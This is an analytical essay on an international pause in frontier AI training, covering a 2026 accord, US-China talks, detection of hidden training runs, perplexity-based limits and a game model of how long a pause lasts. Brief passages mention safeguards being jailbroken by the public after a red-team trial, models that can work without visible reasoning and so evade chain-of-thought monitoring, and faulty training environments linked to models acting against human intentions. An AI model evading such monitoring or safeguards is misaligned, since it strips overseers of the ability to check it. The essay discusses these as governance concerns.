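On 29 September, while OpenAI's most capable models were still on hold, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX.

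Each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The text says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law eventually. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

These promises don't limit training or slow it down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is not a pause, or even a step in pacing, though outside auditors would be useful to any later agreement. Amodei signed it and said the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

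Two months later Amodei's second essay proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. On the same day Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with the limits rising as the laboratories showed their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

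The OpenAI proposal comes closer to a moratorium than pacing does, because a laboratory that reached the limit and could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop there. The proposal's value would depend on who judged the safeguards and how the limit was measured.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which nearly match, though the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange was due in November.

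The US-China incident channel has only been outlined. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

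Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement restricts one use of AI but not its development. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

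Reporters compared the incident channel with the nuclear hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, a few weeks before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The comparison is only mildly encouraging, because by then American and Soviet negotiators had spent five years arguing about how to stop nuclear tests and had already tried one pause. The United States and China have not publicly begun to negotiate a limit on AI training.

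### The case for and against an international pause

Scher and colleagues see a collective action problem. Company leaders who fear frontier AI keep building it because they expect others to build it anyway, so only an agreement that covers everyone can stop them. A halt would also give societies time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so people who doubt that AI could escape human control might still support one.

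They acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also reduce the American lead. A freeze at the current frontier would preserve that lead, but a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would make everyone train far smaller models, and the United States would lose much of the advantage it gets from having the most chips. This could make the draft more attractive to Beijing and less so to Washington.

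Amodei supports slowing down but wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone, and Scher and colleagues' own estimate of a six-month lead supports it. It is much weaker against an agreement that also binds China, if each side could check the other's compliance.

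Amodei's other grounds are the benefits of AI and the belief that companies can build it safely. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a pause of decades might delay those cures for people who are ill now. The draft would protect existing models and many specialised uses, but not the more capable general models that Amodei expects to deliver these cures. Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is.

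Neither side can settle that, but Amodei's essays give little support for his belief that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

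In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that holds this view has little reason to want a pause, even one it could verify perfectly.

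Xi sounds closer to the pause's supporters, but his call for cooperation on safety does not amount to an offer to stop. China is behind in chips, by many years in Bessent's view, and a freeze at the current frontier could make that disadvantage permanent. Beijing's interest in a pause would probably depend on where the limit was set.

Some opponents of a long pause think a short one would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest problems, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with the work. Companies will partly test this disagreement as they hand more of their research to AI, but the progress that would make AI useful for alignment research also brings the danger closer.

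Others fear that an agency set up to enforce a pause by tracking chips and watching researchers could serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that without a pause, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and control shared among several states. Their point about the alternative is fair, but the worry remains, because the draft could require surveillance of researchers for decades and governments have often kept emergency powers after emergencies ended.

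## Could a forbidden training run be detected?

A pause on frontier AI would achieve little if a government could keep training in secret. Violations of earlier moratoria and test bans came to light in very different ways, and some barely came to light at all.

| Forbidden act | What gives it away | Who can notice, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test in the air or under water | Pressure wave, flash, radioactive debris | Other states, from outside the country, within hours or weeks |
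| Underground nuclear test | Tremor, sometimes leaking xenon | A global network, within hours, unless the test is very small or muffled |
| Unreported whaling | Observers' counts, DNA in shop meat | Inspectors and researchers, sometimes decades late |
| Mining in Antarctica | Rigs, supply ships, years of preparation | Any party with satellites or inspectors, before production starts |
| Cloning a child | Nothing outwardly visible | Insiders who talk, perhaps never |

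Unlike a nuclear test, a training run produces no fallout or tremor. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre answering customers' questions. The run also leaves a trail of chip purchases, buildings, power lines and employees, though most of this only shows that somebody could train a large model. It is much harder to tell from outside whether they are doing so.

### The size of a hidden site

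The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a violator has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose also that they achieve 35 percent of their top speed.

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 33 days

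At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling roughly double that, so the site needs about 1.4 megawatts, as much as a thousand American homes. It would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A violator willing to wait a year could finish the same run with about 90 chips.

The next table applies the same assumptions to larger runs, each lasting 100 days.

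| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 330 | 0.5 megawatts | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 5 megawatts | $100 million |
| 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 46 megawatts | $1 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (about the size of Grok 4's) | 165,000 | 230 megawatts | $5 billion |

Newer chips are faster, so a violator who could get them would need fewer. Even so, much of the disagreement about verifying a pause arises because people have different rows of the table in mind. Inspectors looking for the run in the first row would have to find one building among millions, while a violator hiding the run in the last row would have to conceal a power supply large enough for a city.

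### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, divides the problem into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a state uses its declared computers as it says, and that it has no large undeclared ones. The second task is closer to the search for secret nuclear tests.

Monitoring is easiest to start at chip production because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Officials could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow its sales. These records would show how many chips exist and who first bought them, but not what the chips are computing or, after several resales, where they are. Manufacturers have sold millions of AI chips, so 1,000 missing ones would be at most 0.1% of the total and could easily go unnoticed among broken chips and scrapped servers.

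Most of the chips that a violator could use in the next few years are already in someone's possession. Scher and colleagues want governments to look for them by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, data on power use and surprise inspections. They reject the easier option of monitoring only new chips because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

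Satellites would find the largest sites without anyone's permission. A 230-megawatt data centre needs substations, cooling equipment and many months of construction, all visible from orbit. A 1.4-megawatt site looks like an ordinary air-conditioned warehouse. Electricity records could help find it, but a state trying to hide the site would control those records. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, which seems right for sites this small.

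Declarations are useful even though a state can lie in them. If every government has to list its data centres, an unlisted one is a violation in itself, and inspectors who find it don't have to prove that anyone trained a model there. The draft treaty applies this idea by requiring any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored building. Refusing to let inspectors in could also count against a state, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

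### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, check them against the records, examine the cabling and question the staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods like these would make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide, and compares hiding one to taking off from a runway without the control tower noticing. The comparison is fair for a site with permanent inspectors, but even they can't see what the chips are calculating, and a violator would probably use another site.

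During ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly because they have to combine their results after every small step, but a small group of chips can run a finished model alone. A treaty could therefore allow fast connections only within small groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds this approach promising because the limits seem harder to fake than other simple measurements and could probably use existing technology. It also lists serious problems. A violator could split one run across several innocent-looking data centres, and the limits suit only the current way of building models. Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training a model and running it, since much of the computing goes into having the model produce trial answers.

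Baker and colleagues describe three stronger technical checks. The first uses security features inside the chips, which could record the chips' work for confidential analysis. This check could eventually have the smallest margin of error, but both sides would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, and owners might have to replace insecure ones.

Another check uses network taps, devices that both sides have examined and that copy the data passing between chips. Analysts then compare this traffic with the work the operator declared.

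In the last method, the operator hands over its program and data, and a separate cluster that both sides trust reruns randomly chosen parts to see whether the results match. Power meters and similar sensors estimate how much computing the whole site did. If the declared work accounts for only 70 percent of that estimate, the operator has to explain the rest. Inspectors could add these sensors to existing chips, but they would need a way to spot programs written to pass a partial rerun, and the same program does not always give identical results each time it runs.

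Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical checks until there is much more research and testing. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity. Leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

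### People who know

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. A training run involves engineers, data specialists and managers, and any of them might tell an inspector. If each insider independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 64 percent with fifty insiders and 18 percent with ten. The 2 percent figure is invented, and a government could make the real chance far lower by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families.

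The earlier cases give little reason to expect insiders to reveal a forbidden training run. None of the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plan made it public, and the true Soviet whaling figures came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Informants matter most for research, which may leave no physical trace. Someone who invents a better way to train models may need only a small cluster for experiments, which satellite images and power data would not reveal. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They would also have inspectors check approved runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

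### How soon the others have to know

Detection has to leave enough time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. In the model, the follower would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. Both countries' computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause, so the same work takes less time the later it starts. After two years, the follower would need less than six months.

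A shorter warning means both countries have to spend more on monitoring to discourage cheating. In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling them means the agreement isn't worth making at all. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumed values for what each country gains, but the mechanism is plausible. A method that takes nine months to catch a violator might be good enough in the first year of a pause but useless in the third.

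### Compute as a substitute for capability

Inspectors can count chips, but the amount of computing used in training is only a proxy for a model's capability, which also depends on algorithms and data. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model at a smaller site, which is harder to find. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, as estimated, a model that now takes 1,000 chips and 33 days would take about 37 chips after three years and 12 after four, fewer than the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and say it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. This is their main reason for restricting research.

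Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new AI laws assumed models would get stronger through ever larger pretraining, the first and traditionally biggest stage of training. Companies were already turning to models that reason at length before they answer, which takes more computing each time someone uses them. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so limiting it would still have an effect, but developers would have other ways to improve models.

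### The perplexity proposal

A limit on what the model can do would avoid some of these problems. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 need a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that laboratories should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

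A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Researchers also call this number the loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

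The German news site KIberblick reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code, a perplexity of 2.7. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7, a perplexity of about 2. Developers would agree not to go below a set score until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

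A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a compute limit, because a laboratory that finds a better algorithm gets a lower score and reaches the limit sooner. An employee of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them.

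Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

The measure is also easy to game, because a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as strong, with almost no drawback. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's further concern that laboratories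 could use the time before they were allowed past the limit to find better ways to train.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but both companies would still have to use the same test passage and keep it out of their training data.

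Kaplan is right that loss should not be the only measure, but Pachocki had already proposed limits that combined perplexity with other measurements. Perplexity is also worth including because limiting it might slow the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety tool that developers now depend on. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

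Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of research that AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing among different uses.

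| Yardstick | What it can miss | How a rival state could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better algorithms and data | Count chips and measure power |
| Perplexity | Reinforcement learning | Run the model on secret test text |
| Ability after training | Skills that nobody tests or that the model hides | Test the finished model |
| AI's share of AI research | Progress that comes from people | Study the company's internal records |

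A company could report any of these measures to an auditor it trusts. Between rival governments, compute has a great advantage because inspectors can estimate it without access to the model. The other measures indicate danger better but require much more access.

### When openness is itself a danger

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because it requires access. A state must see enough of its rival's programme to confirm compliance, but the same access may reveal the rival's weaknesses or show an enemy what to attack. If detecting cheating requires more openness than the rival can safely allow, the two can't reach a deal, even when both would benefit from one. Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness fits this argument well.

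AI makes the risk that inspections will leak secrets worse in one respect. Unlike a missile, a trained model is a set of files that a thief could copy, and a short description of a new training method could save a competitor months.

This problem arises even between friendly organisations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The arrangement is still a partial solution, because METR saw the material itself, and a trusted go-between can examine secrets and publish only its conclusions. But Beijing has no reason to accept an American non-profit's word about an American company.

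Verification researchers hope to replace the go-between with machines. Baker and colleagues want inspection devices that both governments have examined, and analysis that protects models, data and code. In the best case, the inspecting state would learn little beyond whether the declared work followed the rules. This could work in principle, but both governments would have to be satisfied that no component contained a backdoor or a hidden way to leak data. That would be especially hard for checks built into the chips, because American companies design most of the best chips.

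Another option is to check the number of chips in a building. This reveals little about the models the chips train, so a state can disclose it at much lower risk than its code. Governments would still worry about disclosing the locations of data centres that their armed forces use. Gan's model includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the danger of exposure, so a real agreement might fail sooner than the 19 months in the example.

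### Is a pause impossible to verify?

Sceptics are largely right that a training run looks like ordinary cloud computing unless inspectors are on site, and that better algorithms leave no trace. But this doesn't show that a pause is impossible to verify.

A training run as large as Grok 4's would be very hard to hide. Other states could find the site themselves and then demand to know what its chips were doing. If the site also served customers, those states would need inspectors or monitoring devices to verify the answer, and the devices are not ready. Permanent inspectors would be a workable substitute, though governments would dislike them.

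A determined state could probably hide a training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Baker and colleagues' optimism about detection applies to larger runs, because they designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months. In three months, 3,000 of the chips in the worked example would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times the limit.

Missing one such run would do little harm at first. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times as much computing to train. To get ahead of the best models, a violator would need either hundreds of times more computing, which would make the site visible, or much better algorithms. The draft limit is low enough that inspectors could miss some runs, but that margin shrinks with each year of successful secret research. The hardest violation to catch would be several years of hidden research followed by a run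 on a modest cluster, and only informants and spies would have much chance of discovering it in time.

Nobody has tried these methods against a government working hard to evade them. Estimates of how well they work could prove as overoptimistic as the Geneva experts' 1958 figures for detecting underground nuclear tests. Governments should therefore test the devices at cooperative data centres, with skilled people trying to defeat them, before relying on them in a treaty.

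### A limit that outsiders can see

An AI agreement could follow the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and ban only what each side could detect for itself, by forbidding only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish such a run within a few months, a state would need tens of thousands of chips, and other states could find the site that housed them.

This limit would still require more access than the 1963 treaty did. That treaty banned every nuclear explosion in the air, whatever its purpose. Large data centres have many lawful uses, so their owners would have to accept inspectors or limits on the connections between chips. The parties could apply these measures only to the largest sites, which would spare small companies and universities and put fewer secrets at risk.

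A more serious difficulty is that companies would turn to what was still allowed, as the superpowers did when they moved their nuclear tests underground. They would use better algorithms and smaller runs, and the resulting models might be just as dangerous. If algorithms kept improving at the same threefold yearly rate, a run at the 10²⁶ limit in about two years would match a run ten times larger today.

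A narrow ban is therefore possible, but it would only delay dangerous models. It would also give inspectors their first experience inside rival data centres, which the parties would need before they could verify a lower limit.

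## What would keep an AI pause in place

An agreement that inspectors can check may still collapse if one party comes to want the forbidden activity badly enough. This pressure varied widely across earlier moratoria and test bans. How they fared depended largely on what the parties gave up, what they could still do instead, who could block a restart, and the terms for review and exit.

| Restraint | Value given up, and whether it grew | Outlet left open | Who could block a restart | Exit and review |
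|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Small for the superpowers, and it shrank | Underground tests | Nobody | Three months' notice; no set review |
| All nuclear tests since the 1990s | Moderate, and it shrank as simulations improved | Simulations and subcritical experiments | Nobody | Governments can resume when they choose |
| Commercial whaling | Large for a few firms and towns, and it shrank with demand | Objections, research permits, subsistence hunting | Just over a quarter of the votes | Members can leave; the promised review had no deadline for a decision |
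| Antarctic mining | Unknown, and still too small to tempt anyone | Scientific research, including seismic surveys | Any voting state before 2048, then any of the original 26 | No expiry; review possible from 2048, with a slow way out if it stalls |
| Cloning a child | Very small | Research cloning, where national law allows it | Nobody internationally | None |

### The price of stopping

Restraint lasted most easily where states gave up little. By 1963 the superpowers could learn most of what they needed from underground nuclear tests, and no government has wanted cloned children. Whaling states gave up more, but their losses shrank as people stopped buying the meat. Iceland may be the next to stop. AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) reports that the government will submit a bill in February that could ban the hunt. Iceland has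 one whaling company left, and by 9 September hunters had caught 80 of the 150 fin whales allowed under the 2026 quota.

An AI pause would be expensive from the start because companies already sell AI products. It would probably become more expensive over time, since any improvement in algorithms during the pause would make a forbidden training run more rewarding. Nuclear weapons reached a size beyond which more power added little. Bombs a tenth the size of the Soviet Union's 50-megaton design could already destroy a city, and that design never entered service. AI seems to have no such limit, since a more capable model would nearly always be worth having.

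Outside penalties can lead a state to accept a ban that requires it to give up a lot, as American threats over fishing rights did when Japan dropped its objection to the whaling moratorium. Threats to withhold advanced chips could work similarly on states that import them. But the fishing threat lost its force within a few years, and the chip threat would too as China learned to make its own chips. It is also unclear who could put such pressure on the United States. China's control of rare earth processing is probably the nearest equivalent.

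### What the parties could still do

When past rules stopped one activity, people usually moved to the most similar legal one. An AI pause would probably leave several legal alternatives, including selling existing models, building specialised systems for medicine or driving, and doing safety research. These would make the pause much easier to accept, because most firms would keep their customers and researchers would keep their jobs.

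Activities that a ban still allows also preserve the ability to restart the banned ones. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, and the superpowers' laboratories tested more often after it than before, so their weapons designers stayed in practice. Similarly, if a pause let AI companies keep running existing models, they would have a reason to add chips to serve more customers, and the same chips can train new models.

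Safety research is the activity most worth allowing during a pause, because the main point of a pause is to give that research more time. Publishing the work would help distinguish it from forbidden research, as publication would for Russia's seismic surveys in Antarctica, but some safety results would also help a rival build a better model.

### Blocking a restart

The whaling moratorium and the Antarctic mining ban have lasted partly because a minority of member states can block their repeal. But they bind only states that accept them and remain members. Norway objected to the whaling moratorium, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission.

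Rules that are hard to undo can also put governments off joining. An article in the online journal Just Security makes this case against a negotiated moratorium on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. It argues that people tend to remember such decisions as stricter than they were. In 2010, for example, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity only invited governments to consider guidance against climate engineering, and explicitly allowed some small-scale research. The article also warns that a moratorium might constrain only the states and scientists already inclined to behave responsibly.

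Governments can resume nuclear testing without a vote, but they hold back largely because they expect that if they test, their rivals will too. This deterrent works because a rival's test does little immediate harm, so a government could respond months later and lose almost nothing. In AI, the first side to restart could pull ahead while the other was still deciding how to respond. Fear of a matching response would therefore protect a pause only if the other side noticed early and could restart quickly.

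### A clock that runs during the pause

Gan's model, which put the life of a pause at about 19 months in its main example, shows how that time to respond shrinks. The follower, which starts six months behind, gains ground through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

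T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If δ is 13.2 percent and u is 3.9, the follower takes 12 months (T) to catch up. That is twice the six-month lag, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows.

Both countries then agree to pause for 36 months but keep installing chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because doubling the chips does not double the pace of research. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 therefore has twice the research capacity it had when the pause began, and one that waits until month 24 has four times as much. The gap between the two countries still looks the same as on the first day because neither country's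 best declared model has changed.

Gan gives each outcome a score to work out whether cheating pays. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other side does not respond in time. Without inspections, cheating wins. With them, a discovered cheat ends up in a race worth only 1.0. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating does not pay as long as

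1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

Inspectors need at least a 32 percent chance of detecting a breakout to deter it, so deterrence can work even if they would miss two attempts in three. A government that wanted a higher chance of detection would have to spend more.

As the pause goes on, inspectors have less time to reach the same 32 percent, so they have to monitor more intensively, at greater expense to both countries. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race (2.5 minus 1.0), so neither will spend more than that on monitoring.

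| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up | Monitoring bill for each country | Is the pause still worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation holds until month 18.9, when the bill passes 1.5 and the follower would need about 6.9 months to catch up. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. By then the follower could not catch up before the leader's planned restart, so cheating is no longer a threat and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the bill is 1.72 on the first day, and the countries never agree.

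A pause also lasts longer if both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it. The research makes the pause safer and therefore worth more to both sides, so they will give up more to protect it and have less to gain by cheating. In Gan's example, this research cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

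Other changes shorten the pause. If a government needs one month to restart after it discovers cheating, cooperation ends in month 14.8, and if it needs two months, cooperation ends in month 10.9. Cooperation is hardest between similar rivals. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and the two would never reach a deal at the basic monitoring cost. Halving that cost would make a deal possible.

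These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the inputs for illustration and notes that there is no evidence for setting the values each country places on survival and on control. The result also depends heavily on how dangerous a race would be. The main example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At 80 percent, the figure from the paper's own scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart and race, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 28 percent, the pause lasts only a few days, because avoiding the race no longer justifies the monitoring.

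The incentive to cheat also depends on what a follower could do with a temporary lead. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still restart on schedule and be the first to build AI that beats human scientists in every field. Cheating is therefore tempting only if the follower could do something decisive during its months ahead, such as disabling its rival's computers.

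The mechanism is more believable than the dates. A pause becomes easier to violate every month if the stock of chips keeps growing. An agreement could slow this by also limiting new chips, but companies need those chips to serve more customers, and that growth is what makes a pause bearable. Governments would have to choose between a cheaper pause that weakens over time and a more expensive one that lasts.

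### Writing the exit in advance

A pause also needs an agreed way to end. Finke's survey covers treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, to the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and none of them states when its purpose is complete. Some dissatisfied states used withdrawal clauses to leave. Japan's notice in 1934 ended the naval treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against terrorists and hostile states that were never parties to it.

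A pause agreement could state what has to be true before its limits loosen. Scher and colleagues suggest three conditions: a scientific consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single global project that develops AI cautiously under monitoring. Finke finds that conditions closely tied to the danger tend to be hard to verify. A fixed date is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety. Governments could wait for a long period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident, and a good safety record with today's models might not predict the safety of stronger ones.

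Tests of the models can miss weaknesses. In one trial, paid attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none of them made it give harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did it within five days.

Finke therefore proposes a five-year agreement that would immediately create an organisation to draft the conditions over that period. They would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept the conditions, which guards against the organisation being too strict or too lax. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

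The four-month notice period is meant to protect members if a state outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to match the leaders. The fastest frontier site so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction started could resume before the outsider was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. An agreement without one seems unlikely to win American support, since the United States insisted on such a clause in both the 1963 test ban and the Antarctic mining ban.

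The International Whaling Commission has already tried something close to a moratorium with set conditions for lifting it. It accepted its scientists' formula for catch limits in principle but, according to its *Annual Report 1999* (1999), would not consider limits above zero until work on inspections and other issues was complete. Drafting good conditions was easier than meeting them, because members who disliked whaling had no reason to let that happen.

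Finke's plan avoids that trap because its limits lapse unless the parties agree to keep them. But a government that wants to resume only has to reject every draft and wait for the fifth year. The lapse could be more dangerous than the delay, because all the parties would start racing again on a date they had known for years.

They would also start with far more computing power. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Growth would probably be slower with large training runs forbidden, but even a tenth of that increase would allow a huge jump in the first month after the pause. Finke wants the limit to rise in steps instead of disappearing, and any agreement with an end date would need this.

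The Antarctic clauses offer a better model, because the mining ban continues if a review fails, but states can leave if a few block an amendment the others have adopted. An AI agreement could combine this with Finke's organisation. The limits would continue by default, but a state could leave if a large majority accepted the conditions and found that developers had met them, yet its partners still blocked any loosening. This arrangement would have answered the whalers' main complaint.

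The Antarctic timetable would be much too slow for AI. A lawful exit takes five years from a blocked amendment, while Gan's follower could catch up in weeks. An AI agreement would probably have to shorten this to months. Even then, a party might lose patience during the review, so the default matters less than whether both governments still think they are better off in the agreement.

### Reasons to expect failure

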